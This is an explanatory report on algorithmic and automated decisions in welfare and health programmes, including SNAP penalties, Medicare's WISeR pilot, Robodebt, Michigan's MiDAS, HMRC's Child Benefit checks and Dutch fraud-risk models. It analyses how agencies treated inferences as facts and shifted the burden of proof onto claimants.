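The federal government now pays the full cost of SNAP benefits, while the states decide who receives them. H.R. 1, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025, makes states with high error rates pay part of the cost from October 2027. According to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026), a state with an error rate between 6% and 8% will pay 5% of its benefit costs. The share rises to 10% for error rates between 8% and 10%, and to 15% above that. States can use either their 2025 or their 2026 error rate for the first bill. Jefferson Public Radio's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that states with the highest rates get more time to improve.

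Only nine states had SNAP error rates below 6% in 2025, when the national rate was 10.62%. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, calculated that states would owe about $9 billion in total at 2025 rates, according to Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026). States must also pay 75% of SNAP's administrative costs from October 2026, up from 50%, which leaves less money for the caseworkers who might prevent errors.

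The steps in the scale give states a strong incentive to reduce errors when they are near a boundary. A state that pays out $2 billion a year in benefits owes $100 million at an error rate of 7.9% and $200 million at 8.1%, although the difference in mistaken payments is only $4 million. Such a state could reasonably spend tens of millions of dollars on software marketed as a way to find those errors.

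SAS, a data and AI company, advertises its SNAP product by saying that a "nice-to-have" has become a "must-have". Michigan now has an AI tool that reads cases before payment, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). In November 2026, Marketplace reported that states were spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications for mistakes.

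Reason argues that the penalty is working, citing a survey in which states reported investing in training, quality checks and new technology. New Jersey's human services commissioner says the penalties will do nothing to improve accuracy. The survey shows only that states responded to the threat of a penalty, not whether their investments will help more households get the right amount.

A bigger worry is that the error rate leaves out eligible families who get nothing because the state wrongly turned them away. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026) explains that the rate covers payments that are too high or too low, mostly through unintentional mistakes, and does not measure fraud. USDA tracks wrongful denials separately, and its 2023 figures, which Ho and colleagues cite, show that states handled nearly half of SNAP denials improperly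 or without adequate notice. In the cost formula, the law assigns a high cost to wrong payments but none to wrong refusals, so a state can lower its bill by demanding another payslip from every doubtful household, even if some eligible families give up.

### WISeR: reviewers who earn a share of the savings

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, has gone further by linking private companies' income to individual refusals. In January 2026 it began a pilot named WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Doctors there must either ask for advance approval, called prior authorisation, for certain procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine, or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. Private technology companies carry out the reviews, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS),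 which runs Medicare, encourages them to use AI.

CMS has reason to worry about waste. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds, rose by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), the companies receive a percentage of the spending they avert. Suppose Medicare normally pays $1,000 for a procedure, and its regular contractors used to refuse 3% of such claims. CMS then counts a refusal by the company as a saving of $970. With a hypothetical 10% share, the company would earn $97 for the refusal and nothing for an approval.

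CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to confirm every refusal. The company earns only one payment however many times a doctor resubmits a request, and it bears the cost of reviewing each resubmission, which gives it a reason to get the first answer right. CMS also audits the companies, cuts their pay for inaccurate or late decisions, and takes the payment back after a successful appeal. But if a doctor drops a justified request because the paperwork takes too long, there is no appeal, and the company keeps its share unless an audit finds the mistake.

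Medicare's regular contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the companies' findings, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's (2026) summary of a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A regular contractor can therefore issue a refusal it cannot change. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) concluded that the notice behind the programme substantially affects the rights of patients and providers, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress first.

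The start was difficult. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters from early 2026 in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three days. The company accepted responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks.

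In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) argues that the released records show widespread delays and denials, as well as reported harm to patients. Her employer, the digital-rights group EFF, sued CMS to obtain the records. Hanson is more cautious because the letters do not show that anyone lost necessary care.

Doctors have also performed fewer of the procedures. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that compared the six states with the rest of the country. It found that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the first six months and the other targeted services by 19.5%. One of the researchers said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The savings alone cannot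 show which it was, because Medicare saves the same amount in either case. An evaluation cited by CMS found that an earlier approval scheme for repeated ambulance journeys had no adverse effect on quality or access, so a fall in use need not mean harm. Any requirement to ask permission might also have reduced use, with or without AI.

### Why a system becomes hard to stop

Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, says in Axios that for more than a year and a half after the start, the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked. He says the state also hadn't projected how much care would be cut, and that he eventually worked out the algorithm himself.

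An agency can gradually lose the knowledge of how to calculate benefits. Caseworkers who once did it by hand retire, and their successors learn which screens to fill in. The vendor writes the code and may refuse to disclose it because it is proprietary. The agency then has to ask the vendor whether a strange result is an error and pay for the correction. A rival company would need to rebuild years of rules before it could take over.

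By then, switching off a faulty system may do more immediate damage than leaving it on. If the software calculates every household's monthly payment, stopping it halts the correct payments along with the wrong ones, so managers will tend to keep it running and repair what they can. WISeR is easier to end because Medicare's regular contractors still process the claims and could pay them without the extra review. Other agencies could keep a similar fallback by having staff process a small sample of cases by hand every month, which would also reveal errors. But this routine could easily be cut from the next budget, since in most months it seems to produce nothing.

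### When an error travels between agencies

An official who understands the system and spots a mistake may still be unable to correct it, because the mistake is in another organisation's database. *A theory of the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (Widlak and Peeters) examines how data exchange affects procedural justice, organisations' decisions and the data themselves. The term "infrastructure-level bureaucracy" draws attention to the network of databases, whereas an older view of bureaucracy would focus on one office and its files. Their earlier study of the Dutch civil registry, *The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018), is about people excluded by the design of such a system.

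Suppose a town clerk wrongly records that a man has moved abroad. The benefits agency reads the registry overnight and stops his payments, and the health insurer and the tax office apply their own rules to the same entry. The man shows his lease to a benefits official, who corrects the agency's copy, but the next overnight update restores the error. The official has no access to the registry, and the clerk who does may not know that three other organisations acted on the entry. Each organisation followed its rules, so a review of any single decision would find no procedural error.

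Small error rates also add up when a decision draws on several sources. If each of five databases is correct for 99% of people, and their errors are independent, all five are correct for about 95%. Among a million people, about 49,000 would have at least one wrong entry. Not every wrong entry changes a decision, but an agency that knows only its own error rate will underestimate how many people have one.

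An official who sees an error still has to persuade someone with the power to correct it at the source. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, lower-level officials had noticed problems with the tax authority's fraud checks long before the public did. For a single wrong entry, the owner of the original database is best placed to help, if it logs who has read each entry and sends those readers the correction.

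### What automation does well

Manual administration also fails people. The SNAP denials and the month-long waits for unemployment benefits came largely from overloaded offices, and a family may miss the rent while waiting six weeks for a careful official, just as it may when software wrongly refuses its claim. Software applies a rule the same way every time, so it also repeats its mistakes, but one change to the code can correct thousands of cases.

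Some measured evidence suggests that automation speeds up decisions. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, a private insurer, reported that an automated tool could process 88% of approval requests for hip and knee procedures in a pilot, according to CMS. The insurer measured its own tool, and the figure does not measure how many decisions were correct. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) also notes that some private Medicare plans reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear coverage criteria.

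In public benefits, the best example is automatic Medicaid renewal, which spares eligible people a form they might lose or fill in wrongly. Agencies could use the records they check for these renewals to find people who qualify for help but have never applied, and enrol them automatically where the law allows.

These uses differ from the harmful ones mainly in what the software is allowed to do when its result is uncertain. When a Medicaid renewal system cannot confirm that someone still qualifies, the state asks them for information, and nobody has to treat the mismatch as a sign of dishonesty. The British advances model likewise leaves doubtful cases to an official. In Dana's case, an estimate was enough to stop her money. A contractor that receives a share of the savings has another reason to decide doubtful cases against the patient.

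Ho and colleagues argue that agencies should test the combination of software and staff against the process it replaces. They cite the federal tax authority's evaluations of its telephone help line, which gradually added machine assistance, as proof that a large agency with limited resources can do this.

Automatic approval can also harm families. If the software pays a family too much for a year, the agency may demand the money back long after the family has spent it in good faith. The family then bears most of the cost of the mistake, unless the agency writes off overpayments that its own system caused.

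## What happened when calculated estimates were treated as facts about claimants?

Governments in Australia, Michigan and Britain have each demanded or withheld money from thousands of people because of inferences nobody had confirmed. The Australian and Michigan agencies inferred when people had earned their wages, and the British tax authority inferred that families had emigrated. Each inference was a good reason to ask questions, but the agencies recorded it as a finding and left the person to disprove it.

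Australia's Robodebt scheme used division, Michigan's system applied fixed rules, and the British checks compared two databases, none of which required machine learning.

### Robodebt: a year's income spread evenly

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office has income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The welfare agency had compared the two sets of records since the early 2000s and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Its staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, because each case took manual work.

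The government's 2015 budget included a plan to pursue many more. From July 2016, software sent people letters asking them to check their past income online. If someone did not enter their fortnightly earnings, the software divided the tax office's income figure evenly across the period and treated the result as their actual earnings for each fortnight. By one estimate, it could issue 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year.

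Suppose Nadia earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, at A$2,000 each. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Under a simplified income test, she may earn A$150 a fortnight freely and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. Averaging produces this debt:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

(A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.50 = A$425 of benefit "overpaid" each fortnight

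13 × A$425 = A$5,525

Nadia owes nothing. But suppose Omar earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for 13 fortnights and reported no earnings. He owes A$5,525. Their files are identical, with A$26,000 of annual income, 13 fortnights of benefit and no declared earnings, so an official has to see payslips or bank statements to find out which of them owes money.

The errors don't cancel out over the year, because averaging moves income from the fortnights when Nadia was not claiming, where it had no effect on her benefit, into the fortnights when she was. Even someone who claims all year can end up with a false debt. If the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and Nadia claims all year, she correctly receives nothing while she works and A$600 in each of the 13 fortnights when she doesn't, or A$7,800 in total. Under averaging, she would be entitled to A$175 in each of the 26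 fortnights, or A$4,550, so she would appear to owe A$3,250.

Averaging works only for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the public inquiry into Robodebt, explains on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. He singles out students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who works through the summer and studies for the rest of the year has an income pattern much like Nadia's.

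#### From a debt to an accusation

The inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023 that the agency's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reprints, the Commission also describes internal legal advice about penalties. The advice seems to have been based on the idea that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income, which the Commission called "an extraordinary assumption". On that basis, the agency would have penalised Nadia for not reporting income she never earned.

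She could disprove the debt by producing her payslips. But the scheme covered debts going back to 2010–11, and some were older than the period for which the tax office tells Australians to keep records. A former employer might have closed or lost its files. A Senate committee that examined the scheme in 2017 saw a conflict of interest, because the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their real income.

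#### Warnings

Before the scheme began, officials had legal advice that it did not comply with the legislation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated in 2017 after many people complained. His office recommended clearer letters, help with gathering evidence and a reassessment of existing debts, but it did not tell the department to stop averaging. The Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme until it was fair. Colleen Taylor, who worked in the department, also tried to raise concerns that year.

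The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* helps to explain why outside scrutiny achieved so little. It concludes that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled another department in 2015 during the preparation of the Cabinet submission that became Robodebt, and that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. Ombudsmen rely heavily on what officials tell them, so a false account can protect a scheme even from a competent investigator.

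Simple arithmetic shows the basic fault in averaging, but the method stayed in use for two and a half years after the Ombudsman's report. It stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court case *Amato v the Commonwealth* that debts calculated this way were unlawful.

#### Scale, settlements and blame

The published totals differ partly because they count different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports 433,000 victims, and more than A$750 million wrongly recovered from 381,000 of them. The 470,000 that the government promised to refund in 2020 are debts, and one person could have several. The agency had probably overpaid some of these people, but it could not prove this from an average.

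The scheme also failed to save money. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on it and collected A$785 million, most of which it has since had to return.

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that, under its terms, the government paid A$112 million, including legal costs, as interest to certain group members. The government also agreed not to pursue invalid debts and accepted court declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made. The claimants' lawyers appealed the settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission and a later inquiry had exposed misconduct by officials.

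The court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, which provides A$475 million in compensation for the harm itself, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the average is about A$3,800 each. Katherine Prygodicz, who led the case, had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

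The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and made 57 recommendations, some for legal reform. Few individuals have faced consequences. An inquiry by the public service's regulator ended in 2024 with fines and demotions but no dismissals. The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025 after its inspector found that its head should have stayed out of the matter.

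The six were five officials and Scott Morrison, the former prime minister, who was social services minister when the scheme began, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission published its findings that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

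### MiDAS: fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, averaging wages over a shorter period but with a harsher result. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process claims and look for fraud. Michigan employers report wages quarterly, while the agency pays benefits weekly. To compare the two, MiDAS could spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly across all 13 weeks.

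Suppose Ray earns $1,300 a week for six weeks and then loses his job. He claims $350 a week in benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter, $2,450 in all. His employer correctly reports that he earned $7,800 that quarter. Averaging this over 13 weeks gives $600 a week, so Ray seems to have concealed a wage in each of the seven weeks when he had no work.

Robodebt mostly produced claims that people owed money, but MiDAS also determined whether they had lied. The software sent Ray a questionnaire asking whether he had intentionally given false information and listing possible reasons. He had ten days to respond. If he missed the deadline or chose certain answers, the system recorded fraud without any official looking at the case. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended.

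Michigan law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Ray could therefore owe $12,250 before interest, the original $2,450 plus a $9,800 penalty, for benefits he was entitled to. The agency could take this from his wages and tax refunds.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed claimants to pursue a claim that agency officials had denied them due process, meaning fair notice and a fair chance to respond. The court had not yet tested the evidence and, at that stage, had to assume that the claimants' account of the system was true.

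#### What the 93% refers to

MiDAS made more than 40,000 fraud findings without human involvement before the agency ended the practice in 2015. The best-known statistic about the system, that 93% of its accusations were wrong, comes from a first review of about 22,000 of these findings. It applies to all 40,000 only if the rest were wrong equally often. Accounts differ on whether the state's Auditor General or the agency itself carried out that review. The agency's fuller review in 2017 found an error rate of about 85% across all the automatic findings.

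"Wrong" here means there was no fraud. Some of these people may still have received too much because they or the agency made a mistake, and would have owed back the excess but no penalty.

The 2017 review also covered about 22,600 fraud findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong too. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But with so many errors even when staff were involved, requiring another employee to sign off would not solve the agency's problem. Staff were working with the same averaged wages and unanswered questionnaires as the automated system.

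Accounts also differ on how many of the accused went bankrupt. A reliable number would be hard to produce anyway, because people who have recently lost a job are more likely to go bankrupt even if no one accuses them of fraud.

The main case in the state courts was *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants' time limit for suing ran from the day the state took their money, not from the day it sent them a notice. In 2022 it ruled that they could seek damages from the state for breaching their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The state agreed later that year to settle for $20 million.

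### Child Benefit: a missing return flight

About 6.9 million British families receive Child Benefit from the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). A parent who moves abroad usually loses the right to it, but may keep receiving it for years because HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. HMRC originally estimated the annual loss from such cases at £10 million to £30 million, which it considered cautious.

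Airlines submit passenger details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, before a flight. HMRC compared these with its list of claimants to find people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. As the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains, the airline data record an intention to travel, so a family that cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. The data also covered only flights, so they showed no return for someone who flew out and came home by ferry, or for a family from Northern Ireland who landed in Dublin and drove north across the open border.

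The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who never used their booking because their child had a seizure. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes the case of Simon Pilbrow, who took his wife and children to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying from Heathrow and back. Two years later, HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit.

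#### The check that HMRC removed

HMRC knew about these weaknesses and had planned for them. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked up each person in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax to HMRC. If someone was still working in Britain, HMRC left their payments unchanged. This check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC sent any letters. HMRC found the claimant ineligible in 61% of the remaining 3,656 enquiries, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks.

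HMRC had also expected to use experienced staff for the full scheme, but they were not available when it began in August 2025. HMRC used temporary staff instead, who could not judge the payroll records reliably. Operational and policy staff at a workshop therefore moved the PAYE check to the end of the process. Nobody formally assessed the risk, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

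Two other changes made matters worse. The Home Office search now covered five years of travel instead of twelve months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only afterwards. A twelve-month search would not have included Pilbrow's 2023 holiday. For travel to most European countries, HMRC also began sending people an untested 14-page form with more than 70 questions.

In both the pilot and the full scheme, HMRC suspended payments on the day it opened an enquiry. It defended this by citing the pilot's 61%, but that figure described cases that had already passed the payroll check, and HMRC had since removed the check. In the full scheme, only 38% of the people whose payments it stopped turned out to be ineligible.

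Under the cost formula for thresholds, suspending payments at a 38% probability makes sense only if cutting off an eligible family does less than about 60% as much harm as continuing to pay an ineligible one. That assumption is hard to defend when HMRC could have kept paying for a month and then asked for the money back. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so four more weeks of payments to all 9,010 ineligible claimants would have cost about £1.6 million if each had two children. HMRC estimates the scheme's gross savings at £60 million.

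#### How many families were eligible?

The reported number has changed several times. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reports that HMRC first admitted to 3,673 cases out of 23,794, as of 31 October 2025. That figure covered only the cases it had resolved by then. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in January 2026 that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 people by the end of December. *Child Benefit*, an answer to Parliament by Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026), supports the same figure. Subtracting the 1,109 people who were non-compliant and the 5,637 cases still open from 23,794 leaves 17,048.

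That number is not the final count of families wrongly cut off. In March, HMRC corrected its figures after further quality checks and reported about 9,600 incorrect claims, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The Detail puts wrongful suspensions at about 13,700 based on the revised figures. The National Audit Office's count from April 2026 is 14,156, or 59%, made up of 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible and 5,327 whom it cleared through payroll records. Another 628 cases were unresolved.

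Even these figures are less certain than they look. HMRC ended the claims of people who did not reply, and in January it was treating about 5,600 non-responders as having left the country. Non-responders may therefore make up more than half of the 9,010 "confirmed" ineligible cases. Failure to reply is some evidence that a family has emigrated, since it will often miss a letter sent to its old British address, but a family that has moved within Britain may miss it too. The count may also leave out some ineligible claimants, because after the scheme went wrong HMRC let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain, and some may not have told the truth.

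#### A slow alarm

HMRC tracked the number of incorrect claims it found and the money it saved, but it had no direct measure of what happened to eligible families. Complaints about Child Benefit checks in general did not rise, and the first clear sign of trouble was a rise in phone calls relative to open enquiries. Weekly calls averaged less than 10% of the number of open enquiries in August, but had reached 19% by early November.

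The National Audit Office credits HMRC with changing the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. But its weekly figures show that HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, even though it had recognised in mid-October that it had to act. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries only at the end of the month.

HMRC staff then ran a simplified payroll check on the open cases and by mid-November had automatically restored payments to the 5,327 people they cleared. More than a fifth of the people HMRC had asked to prove that they lived in Britain had an employer who was reporting their British wages to HMRC. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

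### Who had to prove what

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Child Benefit checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the records contained | Income over a long period | Wages for a quarter | A departure without a matching return |
| What the agency inferred | Equal earnings in every fortnight | Equal earnings in every week, then an intention to deceive | Emigration |
| What the person had to show | Actual earnings, sometimes from years earlier | An innocent explanation, within ten days | Residence in Britain, within a month |
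| Human check before the agency acted | Investigation by staff, largely removed in 2016 | None for more than 40,000 findings | Staff suspended payments, but without the payroll check |

The agencies had a reasonable argument for asking claimants to supply the facts. The state does not know when Nadia worked, but she does, and asking her costs far less than sending an official to her old employer. Claimants also generally accept that they must answer questions about their income. HMRC compared its approach with asking all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their eligibility regularly, which would have troubled many more people.

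This argument supports sending a letter, and it is strongest when the facts are recent and the claimant keeps her money while she looks for evidence. It gets weaker as the agency waits, because last month's payslip is easy to find but one from six years ago may no longer exist. It fails where the agency already has the information, as HMRC did for anyone on a British payroll. The formal rules on notice and burden of proof differ between countries, but in practice the burden fell on whoever would lose money if no one acted.

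All three agencies also treated a missing reply as if it were an answer. Suppose an agency writes to 100 people, of whom 40 are ineligible. If 90% of the ineligible and 20% of the eligible fail to reply, the agency will not hear from 36 ineligible and 12 eligible people. A missing reply therefore raises the chance that someone is ineligible from 40% to 75%. That is a good reason to investigate further, but closing every case without a reply would cut off 12 people who qualify. The agency would then count those 12 cases as successful detections, so its scheme would seem more accurate as more eligible people failed to reply.

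The British case suggests that requiring a human in the process may not be enough to protect claimants. HMRC says that it did not use automated decision-making and that its staff made each suspension manually. That may be accurate, but the manual step did little for Pilbrow. A temporary worker who saw a missing return flight, and who was not expected to open the payroll record, had almost no grounds to do anything but suspend the payment. In the pilot, staff could check a second source of evidence and drop the case. According to Michigan's figures, staff also took part in many of the wrong accusations there.

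HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, and staff now look at payroll records first. The travel data now include ferries and trains through the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC no longer pursues Northern Ireland families over trips to Ireland. It initially opened 50 cases a week, down from 5,000, and a separate team reviewed every one. Marks (2026) has since told the Treasury Committee that this trial phase was successful and that the checks are now routine. A family with no recorded return flight first receives a shorter letter and keeps its Child Benefit for at least a month while it replies. If the family does not reply, HMRC suspends the payments and writes again. HMRC can still end the claim after another month without a reply.

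## What happened when risk models chose which claimants to investigate?

Robodebt and MiDAS treated an inference about a person as a fact. A risk model only flags applications for officials to examine, so its errors should do less harm. The amount of harm depends on what the investigation involves and on what happens to someone whose file contains a small mistake, which in the Netherlands could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

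### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit that covers between a third and 96% of the hourly cost of childcare, depending on their income. In 2013 Dutch television reported that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants claim other allowances they were not entitled to. More than 800 people had received about €4 million in this way. Parliament demanded stricter checks, and the tax authority, which also pays the childcare benefit, formed a team to look for childcare businesses that helped parents commit fraud.

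The team's best-known case concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven that the local government had reported. A judge found no fraud there, and visits to 16 childminders produced no evidence of any. In 2014 the tax authority classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters anyway, almost all of whom had dual nationality. In many such cases, officials assumed that 80% of the parents were guilty, without any figures to support this. They referred only about 200 of the people they had labelled fraudsters to prosecutors, who obtained 15 convictions and eight settlements.

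The repayment rule determined the size of the debts. If a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year and the benefit covered 90% of it, or €10,800, the parents had to pay the other €1,200. If they could prove only €1,000 of that, a proportionate rule would have had them repay about €200, but the tax authority demanded the whole €10,800. It could do the same over a missing signature or an unreported change in income. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, at first agreed that the law required this. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the authority could weigh what was proportionate in each case.

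Dutch debtors could normally pay what they could afford for two years, after which the authority treated the rest as irrecoverable. Parents whom officials accused of intent or gross negligence lost this arrangement. An internal memo from 2016 recommended applying this label to anyone who owed more than €3,000, although it is unclear whether officials followed the advice. If they did, the family in the example would have counted as grossly negligent because of the size of its debt, which was large only because of the repayment rule.

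#### What the risk model added

The tax authority also used software that flagged some childcare benefit applications as risky, and officials then checked them by hand. One of the software's risk indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch, according to *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, a statement by the Dutch data protection authority. The regulator found that this information was unnecessary and that using it was unlawful. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of European privacy fines.

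A biased choice of whom to check does more harm when the penalties are severe. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch families, and 10% of the files in each group contain a small paperwork mistake. If the software sends 10% of the Dutch families and 30% of the others for review, and is no better than chance at finding the mistakes, officials will catch about 10 Dutch families and 30 non-Dutch ones. Those 30 would each repay a couple of hundred euros under a proportionate rule, but could each owe more than €10,000 under the all-or-nothing rule. Removing the nationality indicator would have spread the demands more evenly between the two groups without making them any smaller.

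Officials in the Eindhoven case did not need a risk score to find the parents, who all used the same agency. The case therefore does not fit well with Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, which gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal. The model helps explain why foreign parents came under suspicion more often, but suspicion ruined parents because of the repayment rule and because officials refused to believe them.

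The tax authority kept a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. It listed 270,000 people for more than six years, often with a false label, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The list included some of the childcare parents but covered far more than benefits cases, as DutchNews.nl (2022) reported when the regulator imposed a second fine of €3.7 million. An official who found a name on such a list could easily mistake an old suspicion for an established fact.

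Estimates of how many parents were wrongly accused in the childcare scandal range from about 26,000 to nearly 35,000. An official who handled objections between 2014 and 2016 told his supervisor that the authority was treating parents unfairly, and an in-house lawyer reported unlawful conduct in 2017, but neither warning changed the policy. The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000 in December 2020 and resigned in January 2021.

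In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined personal data from several government bodies to select people for fraud investigations. The court ruled that SyRI violated human rights, largely because the government disclosed too little for anyone to check whether the intrusion into private life was justified. A model that handles personal data lawfully can still select the wrong people for investigation, and *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) cites Dutch researchers who argued that the debate about SyRI should not be only about privacy.

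### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing a model named Smart Check in 2019, and officials wanted to avoid the mistakes other Dutch agencies had made. Until 2007 the city had visited the home of every welfare applicant. After that, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, provided for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

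Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first reading. The city wanted it to send fewer people to investigators and to be right about a larger share of them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model might keep up to 125 people out of debt collection by catching errors before the city overpaid them.

The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefit claims. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model known as an explainable boosting machine. It learns a separate curve for each input, showing how much each value of that input raises or lowers the score, and then adds up the results:

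total = f₁(assets) + f₂(number of addresses) + … + f₁₅(last input)

The model may also add terms for pairs of inputs. A fixed formula converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, and the model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An official can look up exactly how much each input contributed to an applicant's score, which is much harder with most machine-learning models.

This does not help if the model has learned from poor examples. The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations of people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. The label was "investigation-worthy", a broader category than fraud, and the city admitted that its staff had interpreted it subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged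 only about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

#### The first tests

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants and men. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

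Lighthouse Reports published the original model's error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Converted to numbers per 1,000 applicants in each group, they are:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of a flag for someone whose application was fine | 26% | 44% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by most of these measures. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so a city that judged the model only by the accuracy of its flags might have concluded that it was unfair to the Dutch. When problems are more common in one group's files than in another's, improving one of these measures usually makes another worse.

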